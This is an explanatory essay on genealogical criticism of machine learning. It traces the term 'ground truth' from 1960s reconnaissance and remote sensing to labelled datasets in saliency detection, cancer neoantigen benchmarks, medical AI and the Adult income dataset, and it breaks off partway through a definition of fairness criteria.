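# Genealogical criticism of machine learning: using the history of a category to question it

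## What is a genealogy, and what does machine learning take for granted?

In philosophy and history, a genealogy is a history of a concept or practice that shows which choices, interests and accidents produced it, written to change how readers regard it today. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche named this kind of history in the 1880s, and the French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault gave it most of its present form in the 1970s. More recently, historians, sociologists and some engineers have written genealogies of machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of this work is about "ground truth", the reference answers that engineers treat as correct when they train or score a model.

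### Cups and bowls

Supervised learning is the most common textbook form of machine learning. For example, suppose a team wants a program that sorts photographs of crockery into cups and bowls. The team collects 1,000 photographs and pays people, called annotators, to look at each one and choose a word for it. The chosen word is the photograph's label, and the fixed list they choose from, here just "cup" and "bowl", is the label scheme. Where annotators disagree, the team chooses a single label to record, often by majority vote.

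The team then splits the labelled photographs into a training set of 800 and a test set of 200. The program, which engineers call a model, predicts a label for each training photograph, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that later predictions are closer to the recorded labels. The team keeps the test set away from the model until training ends. If the model's predictions then match the recorded labels on 180 of the 200 test photographs, its accuracy is 90 per cent.

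An image classifier takes a photograph *x*, which has a recorded label *y*, and outputs a prediction *f(x)*. Accuracy is the share of test photographs for which *f(x)* = *y*, and training also works by comparing *f(x)* with *y*. Neither calculation has a term for what the object in the photograph really is. Both use the recorded label instead, so if the label is odd, a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the odd label.

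Now suppose that 30 of the test photographs show wide tea vessels without handles, which the team had told its annotators to label as bowls. The model guessed "bowl" for 25 of them and "cup" for five. The team then decides that anything made for drinking tea is a cup, and it changes the 30 labels. Twenty-five matches become errors and five errors become matches, so the total drops from 180 to 160 and the accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, although the model and the photographs have not changed. Both figures are correct, because each measures agreement with a different decision about cups. A dishwasher manufacturer and a museum might reasonably make different decisions. The team could also have added a third label or recorded how the annotators' votes had split.

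Not every label is this loose. No reasonable scheme would label a cup as a giraffe, and competent annotators would agree on many photographs. But someone still had to choose which distinctions to draw and how to handle the awkward cases, and the accuracy figure doesn't show those choices.

### Nietzsche on punishment

Foucault brought the word "genealogy" into academic use, taking it from Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Hill (1998), in *Genealogy*, describes both men's work as historical critique that aims to overturn norms by revealing their origins. Nietzsche used psychology to attack modern ideas of equality, while Foucault used small-scale sociology to attack modern forms of domination.

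Sections 12 and 13 of the *Second Essay*, in Standard Ebooks' edition, are the most useful pages of Nietzsche's book for a critic of technical categories. There he complains that earlier historians of morals find some purpose that punishment serves, such as revenge or deterrence, and assume that punishment came into being for that purpose. He argues that this method is almost bound to get the past wrong, because whatever exists is sooner or later taken over by some stronger party that turns it to a new use, and the new use obscures the old one. We therefore can't learn how an organ or a legal institution arose from what it is good for, even if we know that perfectly well.

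Nietzsche then separates the procedure of punishment, a fairly stable sequence of acts, from the meaning people attach to it, which keeps changing. He supposes that the procedure is older than its use as punishment. He lists eleven purposes it has served, among them making the offender harmless, compensating the injured party, fixing something in the memory, and holding a festival over a beaten enemy. By his own day, he says, these had fused into a unity that cannot be defined, because "it is only that which has no history, which can be defined".

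There is little evidence for this. Nietzsche assumes by analogy that the procedure is older than its purpose, and he admits that his list rests on "comparatively small and accidental material". The encyclopedia entry *Philosophical Genealogy* (2025) reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called Nietzsche's genealogies "Just So Stories", along with some kinder verdicts. But the logical point that present use is poor evidence of origin doesn't depend on the anecdotes. The same reasoning makes a disreputable origin poor evidence of present use, which is one reason philosophers still argue over whether origins can justify criticism at all.

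### Foucault's version

Foucault turned these hints into a method in *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (Foucault, 1977), an essay he published in French in 1971. He starts from three German words that translators usually translate as "origin". *Ursprung*, where Nietzsche stresses it, means a pure first moment at which a thing already had its essence and was most perfect and nearest to the truth. Foucault rejects the search for any such moment. He takes *Herkunft* to mean descent, the many scattered events that went into something we now regard as one thing. *Entstehung* is emergence, the point at which the thing arises from a clash of forces, and no one can take credit for the result.

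A genealogist studies descent and emergence. According to Foucault, a genealogist who looks for a thing's essence at its beginning finds either none or one "fabricated in a piecemeal fashion from alien forms". He borrows an example from Nietzsche, in which scholars' devotion to truth and precise method grew, without anyone planning it, out of their passions, their hatred of one another and their endless quarrels.

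In a footnote, Foucault claims that Nietzsche often uses *Ursprung* and *Herkunft* interchangeably in the main body of the *Genealogy*. *I am simply a Nietzschean*, an essay on Foucault's debt to Nietzsche, calls this unlikely, since Nietzsche writes of the long history of the *Herkunft* of responsibility and an origin (*Ursprung*), strictly speaking, cannot have a long history. If that is right, the contrast between the two words is firmer than Foucault thought, which does not weaken his method.

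Foucault also writes in the essay that genealogy is "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary" and needs a great mass of source material, so a clever story about how a category might have arisen is not enough.

### History, etymology, archaeology

*Philosophical Genealogy* draws on the anthropologist Bruce Knauft to distinguish genealogy from plain history. On this account, historians look for causes that would bring about similar events again under similar conditions, while genealogists hold that the same conditions might have led to a different outcome. This seems unfair to historians, since many of them write about the role of chance, and the entry concedes that the distinction isn't absolute.

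Saar gives a better criterion, based on the choice of object, in *Genealogy and Subjectivity* (2002). A genealogist picks something that seemed to have no history worth mentioning, and whose meaning or authority changes once people learn that it has one. Learning the history of the idea of a "normal" person may change how people regard that idea, while learning the history of the bicycle pump doesn't change how they regard bicycle pumps. Saar adds that genealogists always write about their own culture, which makes genealogy a form of self-criticism. In the 1990s, Philip Agre, who had trained in artificial intelligence, brought this kind of historical self-criticism to his own field.

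Genealogy differs from etymology because it follows a practice rather than a word, and a practice may change completely while the word for it stays the same. Foucault criticizes Paul Rée, whose history of morality Nietzsche had attacked, for assuming that words had kept their meaning.

"Archaeology" was Foucault's name for his earlier method. In *The Order of Things* (1966) he tried to describe the unspoken rules that governed what could count as knowledge in a given period, and he found two breaks in them, one in the seventeenth century and one at the turn of the nineteenth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault (1926–1984)* explains that he described what had changed but set aside the question of why. Such a comparison can show that people once thought very differently and apparently managed just as well, but not how one way of thinking gave way to the next. According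 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003), archaeology therefore left out perhaps the strongest argument that present ideas are not necessary, and Foucault meant genealogy to supply it. He never gave up archaeology, since a system of thought has to be described before anyone can explain how it arose.

### The prison as model case

Foucault's first book-length genealogy, published in 1975, studied how European states came to lock up criminals instead of torturing or killing them. It opens with two scenes of punishment eighty years apart, which Stewart summarises in *Foucault on Power, Bodies, and Discipline*. In 1757, French executioners tortured, quartered and burned Damiens, who had tried to kill Louis XV. The second is little more than a timetable for young prisoners.

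Foucault accepts that some of the reform was enlightened, but he argues that it also gave the authorities a more effective kind of control. The familiar account explains the reform only by Europeans having become more humane. He also argues that no central body designed it, and that techniques people had developed for other, often harmless purposes converged on the prison. One of these, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was the examination, familiar from schools and hospitals. An examiner observes people, measures them against a standard and writes down the result. Officials can then use the accumulated records to work out averages, norms and categories, which they apply to the next person.

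Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* makes Nietzsche's argument about punishment using archival evidence. Foucault cites court figures even where they make his opening less dramatic. The Parlement of Flanders imposed death in 39 of 260 sentences between 1721 and 1730, and in 26 of 500 between 1781 and 1790, so execution was far from the usual penalty even before the prison took over. He calls the book a genealogy, and he says he learned more about his subject from the prison revolts of his own time than from history, which is why he described what he was writing as "the history of the present".

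### Contingency and naturalisation

A genealogist tries to show that a practice was contingent, meaning that it could have turned out otherwise given the alternatives available at the time. Showing that an alternative was available is harder than imagining one, because it takes research to find, for example, the note of a meeting at which somebody proposed a third label for sorting crockery and lost the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Foucault as reversing Immanuel Kant's approach. Kant looked for what is necessary in features of human thought that seem contingent, while Foucault looked for what might be contingent in things that seem necessary.

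Saar points out that being contingent, or able to be otherwise, does not devalue a thing, so a critic has to say something more. For example, which side of the road a country drives on is contingent, but that is no objection to the rule. Genealogies fall into types according to what more the critic says, and *Philosophical Genealogy* supplies most of the examples.

- A debunking genealogy offers a thing's history as a reason to think a belief unjustified or a concept unfit, as David Hume's account of religion does.
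- A vindicatory genealogy gives a reason to keep the thing, for example by showing what need it meets, as Thomas Hobbes did for the state when he described life without one.
- A problematising genealogy reopens a practice to question without judging it true or false, good or bad.

People rarely notice contingency unprompted, because they come to treat made things as given and forget the choices behind them. This process is called naturalisation. *Discipline and Punish* gives an example from the nineteenth century, when prison experts argued over two American models. At Auburn, convicts slept in separate cells but worked and ate together in total silence. At Philadelphia, they lived in complete isolation. The experts disputed which system better served religious conversion, which drove men insane, which cost less and which made surveillance easier. Foucault observes that the debate concerned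 only how to use isolation. Both sides assumed that prisons should isolate people, so nobody had to defend the idea.

Technical work makes the same kind of forgetting easy. If the crockery team publishes its collection, other engineers download a folder of photographs and a file that lists each photograph's name and label. The file doesn't include the argument about tea vessels, and nobody needs that argument to train a model and report its accuracy. This convenience is much of the reason for sharing data. After fifty teams have reported results, even an engineer who knows about the 30 doubtful labels has a motive to leave them alone, since changing them would make new scores incomparable with old ones. Discussion moves on to whether one model's 91 per cent is really better than another's 90. Like the quarrel between Auburn and Philadelphia, that discussion can be serious and well informed,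 and it can go on for years without anyone asking what counts as a cup.

This reasoning suggests that people in such a field are likely to forget the choices behind its categories. Documents are needed to establish whether that happened to a particular category, and a forgotten choice may still have been a good one. A genealogist of datasets may have one advantage over a genealogist of punishment, because engineers often leave written instructions, old versions of files and dated messages. If the crockery team kept its instructions to annotators, the rule about tea vessels is probably a single line in them.

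## Where does the term "ground truth" come from?

Engineers would call the crockery team's recorded labels its "ground truth". The phrase used to be more literal. In remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface with instruments on aircraft and satellites, ground truth is what people find when they visit the place in the picture.

Much of what we know about the term's history comes from Woodhouse (2021), a radar specialist who wants his own field to stop using it. For *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, he searched two indexes of scientific articles, Google Books, the *New York Times*, a collection of American military intelligence reports from 1911 to 1944 and the online archive of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He searched for the phrase as two words, with a hyphen and as a single word.

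### From a poem to the CIA

The earliest example of "ground truth" in the Oxford English Dictionary is from "The Siberian Exile's Tale", a poem by Henry Ellison published in 1833, where it means a fundamental truth. The dictionary suggests a German model, *Grundwahrheit*, which dates from about 1650. Woodhouse found the same sense in an 1896 article in *Science*, about principles that stand or fall with the truths beneath them. He found another sense in some nineteenth-century religious texts, the truth of everyday life on Earth as opposed to the truth of God in heaven. None of these writers was discussing measurement.

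The measuring sense appears in CIA files on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. A document dated 15 January uses the term without explaining it. Another, from 10 February, describes ground truth as "complete, accurate, and fully documented data on the actual target conditions", including hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, flash photographs, airport logs and an analysis of every exposed material in the target area. A third, from 20 February, defines the term in a footnote as determining "the actual state of terrestrial surface environment" to support airborne sensors. Woodhouse takes the footnote as a sign that the term was not yet common. But the January document doesn't explain the term, so it was probably familiar to some specialists and new to others.

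A later file in the same archive, the CIA's *Airborne and Ground Data Collection Program Final Report File #79* (1964), describes a project to gather data on whether night-time surveillance could add anything to daytime photographs of places that might reveal a military build-up. The planners picked the San Diego Bay area because it had all seven types of target they wanted: a civilian airport, a railway yard, a trucking terminal, a port, a site under rapid construction, a storage facility and a military motor pool. While aircraft flew over by day and night, two-man "ground truth teams" at each site recorded whatever might help someone interpret the pictures later. The purpose was presumably to learn how to interpret pictures of places where such teams could not work.

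The term reached print soon afterwards. The dictionary's earliest example of the remote sensing meaning is a paper by R. H. Alexander from a 1964 symposium, whose proceedings came out in 1965. Alexander wrote that "direct observations at the planetary surface" would be essential to establish ground truth and calibrate the sensors. Woodhouse also found a Texas Instruments report from 1966 and several journal articles from 1968, all using the term as if readers already knew it.

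Woodhouse could not find out who coined the term, or when. He concludes that it came from military reconnaissance, but he found no document that introduces it, and its casual use in January 1964 implies that it is older than anything he found. The CIA's archive holds only what the agency has released, so an earlier example may still be in its unreleased files. Woodhouse did rule out that the term grew out of "boots on the ground", because the earliest documented use of that phrase is from 1980.

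### Calibrating film

By 1967 the term was familiar enough for NASA, the American space agency, to hold a "ground truth session" in Houston. One paper in NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) explains how agricultural researchers in Texas used measurements on the ground to read temperatures off film. An aircraft carried a scanner that recorded heat as lighter or darker shades on film but had no internal reference linking shades to temperatures. Ground crews therefore measured the temperature of several surfaces immediately before, during and after the flight. Analysts measured how dark the film was at the same places and plotted this density against temperature. The relation was linear, so they could convert the density at any other point into a temperature. In one case they used the line from a calibration site several miles away to work out temperatures at 30 places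 on a floodplain.

The scanner averaged the heat of the plants and the bare soil between them, which a hand-held instrument could not do. So the crews took their readings from large, uniform surfaces: a highway, a reservoir, smooth bare soil, and 25-by-30-foot plywood panels they had painted for the purpose. Even when ground truth came from real ground, people chose surfaces that suited the image and sometimes made their own.

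Some specialists soon tired of the phrase. In *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, Hoffer (1971), a forestry professor at Purdue University, told a United Nations panel in Brazil that it had "fallen into disfavor". (Woodhouse cites the talk as a NASA report and dates it to 1972.) Hoffer gave several reasons. Field workers made mistakes, so some ground truth was false. There were often so many variables that one had to wonder what the truth was. And some of the data came from large-scale aerial photographs or measurements of water temperature rather than from the ground. He proposed the term "surface observations" instead.

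Hoffer's doubts came from experience on Purdue's experimental farm, where fields of the same crop did not all look alike in the scanner data because of differences in soil, planting date, fertiliser, disease and row spacing, among other things. An observer could see the rows, but only the farmer or agronomist could supply the planting date or seed variety. In studies of lakes and rivers, a two-hour gap between the reading on the water and the flight was enough to matter. Hoffer concluded that what to record depended on what the researchers wanted to know.

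### From the ground to the image

The media scholars Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020) argue in *Ground truth to fake geographies* that the term's meaning has since changed. Geographers use it to mean checking a picture against a place. In machine learning it means the reference answers, which engineers may obtain by any means. Gil-Fournier and Parikka describe this as a move from the surface of the Earth to the surface of the image.

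Their history starts well before the phrase existed. During the First World War, technicians joined overlapping aerial photographs into large mosaics by finding the same recognisable objects in neighbouring pictures. People had already been using such objects to match photographs to maps. A later example comes from the Magellan spacecraft's pictures of Venus in the 1990s. Nobody could go and check the landforms, so experts labelled them in a sample of the pictures, and researchers used those labels as ground truth for a program that would classify the rest.

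Google's Ground Truth project, which became public in 2012, is a less convincing example. It extracted street names and traffic signs from Street View photographs and added them to Google's maps. Gil-Fournier and Parikka stress that the information passed from one image to another. But someone had driven a car down the street to take the photographs, which is close to what the San Diego teams did.

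The dates also suggest that the two practices overlapped, with some people using images as a reference within a few years of the term's first appearance in print while others continued to walk the fields. At the 1967 session, NASA's Texas researchers already counted Polaroid pictures from a heat-sensitive camera as ground truth, because they could check the aircraft's readings against them. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, reports that the Oxford English Dictionary cites a 1977 source that treats an original image as ground truth. Anuta, Hixson and Swain (1978) described how analysts could label training samples from satellite images, weather data and past farming records "without ground observations".

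A further difficulty is that a speech transcript can also be ground truth, though it refers to no image. Gil-Fournier and Parikka come closer to describing the general change when they observe that the machine learning sense no longer distinguishes between sources of data. The term now refers to how an observation is used rather than where it came from.

### Crop classifiers

By 1969, researchers at Purdue were using the term in pattern recognition, a field that overlaps heavily with machine learning. In *Information processing of remotely sensed agricultural data*, Fu, Landgrebe and Phillips (1969) proposed pattern recognition techniques for telling crops apart in scanner data. Their colleagues' reports show what role ground truth played in this work.

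Huang (1969), in *Per Field Classifier for Agricultural Applications*, used data from an aircraft scanner that recorded twelve numbers for each point in a field, one for each band of the spectrum. He used "ground truth data" to estimate the average and spread of these numbers for each crop class *i*, and from these he got a probability density *pᵢ(x)*. He calculated a density *g(x)* for each test field in the same way, then assigned the field to the class with the largest overlap ∫√(*g(x)pᵢ(x)*) d*x*, which is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. Apart from the mathematics, his procedure was the same as the crockery team's. In one area, the program assigned 75 of 81 fields to their recorded class.

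Three of the six errors there were stubble fields that the program classified as pasture. In another area, Huang treated pasture and stubble as a single class, which made that error impossible. He gave a sensible statistical reason, that their distributions were so close, but the correct answer for a field of stubble still depended on which area it was in.

Landgrebe (1969), in *Automatic Processing of Earth Resource Data*, made this kind of choice into a rule. He described Purdue's classification software, which took two inputs, scanner data and ground truth, and processed each in a separate module. The researcher began by proposing categories that had to be both worth knowing about and statistically separable in the data. So the limits of the instrument partly determined the label scheme before any scoring began.

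During the 1970s, ground truth became more like a modern data file. *Ground truth management system to support multispectral scanner /MSS/ digital analysis* (Coiner and Ungar, 1977) describes a computer system that converted field observations into a grid with the same pixel size as the scanner's image, so that analysts could compare the classifier's output with the ground truth pixel by pixel. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach* (Joyce, 1978), written for NASA, explains how to collect such data for land cover maps. As Tollmann notes, the report recommends at least three training sites for each type of land cover and warns that a site that looks uniform to a person may look less uniform to the machine.

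These reports already contain a method and vocabulary that present-day machine learning shares, but how the term passed from crop mapping to computer vision or speech recognition remains undocumented. Neither Woodhouse nor Tollmann traces it. Engineers in those fields may have borrowed the term from remote sensing, picked it up from military projects, or reinvented it from the old sense of a fundamental truth.

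The term spread across many disciplines. Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote sensing articles since 1965 with "ground truth" in the title, abstract or keywords, and a further 27,348 in other disciplines. Computer science and engineering accounted for 22,302 of these, more than three times as many as remote sensing. He also found 598 articles in neuroscience, 117 in psychology, 57 in economics, 39 in nursing and 11 in veterinary science. These counts don't show who took the term from whom, or in which sense each author used it.

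### Woodhouse's case against the term

Woodhouse bases his objection to the term on measurement theory, particularly the international standard ISO 5725-1 (1994), rather than on the term's military past. The standard defines the "trueness" of a measuring method by comparing its results with an accepted reference value. The difference between the average result and that value is the method's bias. Precision describes the scatter of repeated results, and accuracy combines trueness and precision. The reference value may come from a known sample, a standard material or another method of measurement.

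Suppose a satellite measures a lake's temperature as 21 °C on average, while a thermometer on a boat reads 20 °C. If we accept the thermometer as the reference, the satellite's bias is one degree. But if the thermometer reads half a degree low, the satellite's actual bias is only half a degree. Woodhouse argues that "ground truth" is only a colloquial name for an accepted reference value, and that the term hides the possibility of errors in the reference by treating it as correct by definition.

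Woodhouse allows one exception, for categories. If the question is whether a field contains wheat or potatoes, the answer is true or false, and a person standing in the field has the best view. The same goes for whether a military target is a tank. He conjectures that this similarity helped the term spread from reconnaissance to crop mapping, and that scientists then extended it to quantities it did not suit.

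One such quantity is albedo, the share of incoming sunlight that a surface reflects. Woodhouse takes the example from Ryan and colleagues, who compared satellite measurements of the Greenland ice sheet with those of automatic weather stations in 2017. A station's sensor covers at most about 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covers about 214,000. The team used a drone to photograph the variation within a pixel, and found that the stations overestimated its albedo by up to 10 per cent. The sensors worked properly, but each measured a small patch that did not represent its surroundings. Ryan's team added that researchers often regard the station as ground truth and therefore blame the satellite for any disagreement.

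Woodhouse's other example is the height of a forest. Radar gives a figure called the scattering phase height, which depends on everything in the canopy that returns the signal. Researchers usually treat it as an inferior estimate of canopy height and check it against measurements from the ground. But researchers on the ground can't measure canopy height directly. They measure individual trees and combine the results, and Woodhouse lists seven ways of doing so, including a plain average, an average that gives thicker trees more weight, and the mean of the 100 tallest trees per hectare. These methods can give answers that differ by several metres for the same group of trees, while the radar figure has only one definition.

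That makes the radar figure precise, but not necessarily useful. A forester who wants to sell timber needs its height, however many competing definitions there are. Woodhouse accepts that the best measurement depends on the purpose, and would be content with a plainer name such as "reference measurement" or "best available measurement". He would keep "ground truth" only for categories, and only when the observation on the ground is close enough in time and place to the one from above.

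Classifiers predict categories, so his exception covers much of machine learning, but he restricts it to categories that are clearly distinct. Woodland shades into forest, and a person standing among the trees still has to decide where to draw the line. Similarly, no instrument will find the width at which a cup becomes a bowl. The ISO definition applies where we can conceive of a true value, as we can for the albedo of a patch of ice. Better instruments would bring us closer to that value, though nobody will ever know it exactly.

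Woodhouse has less evidence for his claim that the phrase itself narrows how scientists think. He argues that it teaches students to trust the measurement on the ground and "leaves no room for doubt". The remark by Ryan's team about misplaced blame supports him. But Hoffer and his colleagues used the term and still worried about timing, mistakes and variation within crops, so it does not rule out careful work.

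### The word and the practice

According to Tollmann, some political geographers question ground truth because of its military origins. But reconnaissance analysts and crop scientists both need to compare pictures with reports from the place, and the comparison is no less reliable even if the analysts named it first. The practice is also older than the name, if Gil-Fournier and Parikka are right about the photographic mosaics. Foucault criticised Rée for assuming that words had kept their meaning, and that criticism applies here too, because "ground truth" has been used for activities as different as a team working with instruments in a San Diego railway yard and an analyst labelling satellite images at a desk.

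The history shows that the name could have been different. In 1971, Hoffer proposed "surface observations" to an audience of specialists and gave good reasons for it. We can't know whether that term would have made anyone more careful. Hoffer himself kept "ground truth" in his title and used both terms in his conclusions.

This history also helps explain why the phrase still suggests independent evidence. In 1964 the men on the ground could open a door, read an airport log or touch a surface, and so learn things the aircraft's sensors had missed. An annotator labeling a photograph for a machine learning dataset usually has only the photograph and a list of instructions.

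## How does a label come to count as ground truth?

A team writes those instructions late, after it has settled on the problem and the photographs. The annotator can only choose among the answers the team has left open. Ground-truthing is the whole process of deciding on the problem, the inputs and what will count as the right output. The sociologist Florian Jaton has probably done more than anyone to document it. In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, Jaton (2021) divides the work into defining the problem, assembling the data and labelling the targets.

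Jaton calls the results of these decisions "biases", but he doesn't mean it as a criticism. He takes the word from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a program with no prior biases could only classify a new case by looking it up among the old ones. Even when a program learns from unlabelled data, its makers need a reference to show that it works. Jaton looked at four prize-winning image-processing papers on such programs, and each used a labelled dataset to score its results.

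### What catches the eye

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows one project in a computational photography laboratory at a European technical institute, where Jaton sat in on the work for two years from November 2013. Two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher ran the project. They wanted to write a program for saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a picture that first attract a viewer's attention, and which could help to crop or compress photographs. Jaton recorded their weekly meetings in the cafeteria and collected their documents.

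People disagree about what catches their eye, so for years nobody had a ground truth for ordinary photographs. To get round this, Liu and colleagues redefined the task in 2007 so that their program only had to find the single most salient object in a picture. From about 130,000 photographs, they picked 20,840 that they judged to contain only one salient object. Three people each drew a rectangle around the object in every picture, and Liu's team kept the roughly 13,000 pictures on which the rectangles shared at least 80 per cent of their pixels. They then chose 5,000 of these at random, had nine more people label them, and averaged the nine rectangles for each picture.

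Liu's team produced agreement partly by throwing out the pictures people disagreed about. A high score on the remaining pictures is evidence that a program can find an obvious object, but little evidence of how it handles crowded scenes.

The team put its dataset online, and other researchers could then publish a paper by beating its scores. A year later, Wang and Li noticed that a less precise program could score better against the rectangles. A program that traced a bird's outline exactly would match the rectangle less well than one that also marked the sky around the bird. They outlined the objects in 300 of the pictures by hand, but they kept Liu's rule that a picture has one salient object.

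Jaton's three researchers wanted to drop that rule. Their program would find several things in a picture, including faces, and rank them by importance. No existing ground truth contained such answers, so they made one from 800 photographs, 632 of which showed faces. Most of the photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Many of the researchers' decisions were small. They were wary of a basketball photograph because one of them recognised the players, and they did not want their program to model fame. They also considered asking annotators to trace outlines, but one of them predicted that the annotators would do "a very sloppy job" or else be slow and expensive. They paid about $950 in crowdsourcing fees for 30 annotators to draw rectangles instead.

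The researchers overlaid all the rectangles for each picture, so that regions marked by more annotators scored higher. They used a standard formula to remove the lowest-scoring regions, then spent a week tracing the outlines of what was left. They used 250 of the pictures to design the program and the rest to test it, and it outperformed every published method they compared it with.

In June 2014 a conference rejected their paper. All three reviewers wanted results on the existing ground truths as well. One of the students complained to Jaton that those datasets contained hardly any faces: "You always have a bird or something like this." Jaton adds that the older programs would have performed better on them. He concludes that programs derived from different ground truths are "not commensurable", and that the researchers went wrong by presenting a new definition of the problem as better performance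 on the old one. A year later they submitted the same program and dataset to a smaller conference, this time stressing the dataset, and won a prize for best short paper.

The reviewers had a better case than Jaton allows. Anyone can run two programs on the same test and see which comes closer to that test's definition of a right answer, although subtracting a score on one test from a score on another is meaningless. A poor result on the older pictures would have shown readers what the new program gave up to handle faces. The researchers had also beaten programs built for single objects on a test full of faces and crowds, which favored their own program.

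### Doctors, tumours and voices

Saliency may be easy to criticize because it depends so much on the viewer. In medicine, the right answer should lie in the patient's body. Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*, studied a medical case through published papers and interviews with 12 bioinformaticians who took part in it.

Some experimental cancer treatments rely on neoantigens, fragments of mutated protein on the surface of a tumour that the patient's immune cells may recognise and attack. Researchers can rarely observe neoantigens directly, so they predict them from genetic data. By 2016 many teams had written programs for this, and each team judged its program by its own standards. The Parker Institute for Cancer Immunotherapy, a non-profit that the technology billionaire Sean Parker had just founded, set out to supply a common reference. It called the project the Tumor Neoantigen Selection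 Alliance, or TESLA.

The organisers gave competing teams genetic data from nine patients with skin or lung cancer. Twenty-five teams sent back complete lists of candidates, some with 50 entries and some with as many as 100,000. Testing them all in a laboratory would have cost too much, so the organisers tested 608, mainly each team's top five and the candidates that appeared most often in the teams' top fifties, and 37 passed. The tests took about six months and, by the participants' estimates, cost between $5 million and $10 million.

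Some participants complained that the organisers had passed over their candidate neoantigens because too few rivals had proposed them. The complaint had merit, because a neoantigen that existing programs ranked low had little chance of entering the reference that people would use to judge future programs.

In 2021, Westcott and colleagues raised a more serious doubt, pointing out that the tests measured the reactions of immune cells already present in the patient. In advanced cancer those cells often work badly, so the tests may have missed neoantigens that a treatment could have prompted new cells to attack. One participant told Jaton that a neoantigen might also pass the tests without being an effective target in the clinic. The participant kept using the dataset anyway and called it "still an important benchmark". Replacing it would have meant paying for the whole process again, and no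 standard test yet reflected the new findings.

Jaton fears that when so many people depend on a benchmark, they have a motive to play down awkward results. That is plausible, but he gives no example of a researcher doing so, and the man he quotes was open about the problem.

Hospitals that buy such programs also face this difficulty. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five machine learning tools. The study lasted 11 months, according to their article *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*. All five tools had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in use. When the managers looked for reasons, they began to ask how certain the labels were.

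Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing experts' "know-what" from their "know-how". A label records a verdict, for instance that a growth is malignant, but not how the doctor reached it, which might have involved an older scan, a call to a colleague or a decision to wait. This may well be part of the explanation, but a tool can also perform worse than expected because the hospital's patients or machines differ from those in the test data, and a study of one hospital can't easily separate these causes.

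People who make ground truths for medical AI often know the weaknesses of those labels. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper for a leading machine learning conference, takes several examples from Charlotte Högberg's 2025 study of researchers who develop medical AI. In one project, experienced neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices, and the developers used the painted images as the correct answers. Developers tended to prefer labels from elite hospitals. Because human experts had made the labels, developers trusted them more but also worried about misjudgements. *Position* also quotes a phrase from the study that describes ground truths as "assumptions we need to make". If these developers are typical, naturalisation mostly happens later, among people who download the finished dataset.

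Other annotators have less say. In *Whose Truth?*, Miceli (2022) studied outsourcing companies whose employees produce labels under precarious conditions and constant surveillance, cut off from the rest of the project. If these employees think a category makes no sense, they may have nobody to tell, whereas a neurologist can tell the developers.

In some projects it isn't clear that there is anything to label. For *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, Kang (2023) interviewed people in the machine listening industry, which builds programs that analyse voices. He found that the industry reduces complex qualities such as emotion and personality to quantities. His method, ground truth tracing, writes out in ordinary language each step by which a quality becomes a number and asks what assumptions that step relies on.

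One of Kang's cases is a program that listens to a job applicant's voice and predicts whether the person will fit into a team. Training it requires examples of people who did and did not fit. A developer might use managers' ratings or how long each person stayed, but people also stay in jobs for other reasons, such as having a mortgage. The voice must also contain evidence of whatever the developer chose. Kang concludes that the task is unsuitable for machine learning. He bases this on an analysis of the assumptions rather than a measurement of the program's errors, which seems fair, since any error rate would depend on the same doubtful labels.

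### Fifty thousand dollars

Researchers on algorithmic fairness study whether programs treat groups of people differently. For years, their standard test was a dataset called *Adult*, which Becker and Kohavi (1996) released through a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The dataset contains 14 facts, including age, sex and race, about each of 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

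Accounts of the dataset's original purpose differ. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, describes it as a resource for benchmarking programs "on socially relevant data". But Högberg and colleagues cite a history that Ronny Kohavi himself posted in 2025, which says the data was first used to demonstrate a program for visualising datasets. The two uses may have overlapped, since the notes distributed with the data already list the error rates of 16 learning algorithms. Neither account suggests that the creators were thinking about fairness. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues trace the dataset's use in fairness papers back to 2009, the earliest example they could find. By the time they wrote, there were more than 300 such papers.

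Ding and colleagues tried to find out where the data had come from. The documentation gave the source only as "1994 Census database", which could mean several surveys. They guessed the right one from the notes to a related dataset, then searched its more than 400 variables for those that matched Adult's columns row by row. Of the 15 columns (14 facts and the income label), they matched 13 exactly and another nearly. Their reconstruction also recovered each person's income in dollars, which Adult's creators had left out, so they could move the income threshold and see the effect.

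The $50,000 threshold was high in 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. If the dataset has the same proportions, a program that always answers "no" is right about 76 per cent of the time overall, 88 per cent for Black people and 89 per cent for women. Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on Adult, and it scored 85 per cent overall, 91.4 per cent for Black people and 92.7 per cent for women. Although the model was more accurate for these two groups, it improved on the constant "no" by less than four points for either, compared with about nine points overall.

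They then built a series of datasets with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a model on each. They measured two common criteria of fairness. Write *f(x)* = 1 if the model predicts a high income, *y* = 1 if the person really has one, and *A* for the person's group. The first criterion, demographic parity, requires the same share of high predictions in each group:

P(*f(x)* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*f(x)* = 1 | *A* = *b*)

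Equal opportunity requires this only among people whose income really is high:

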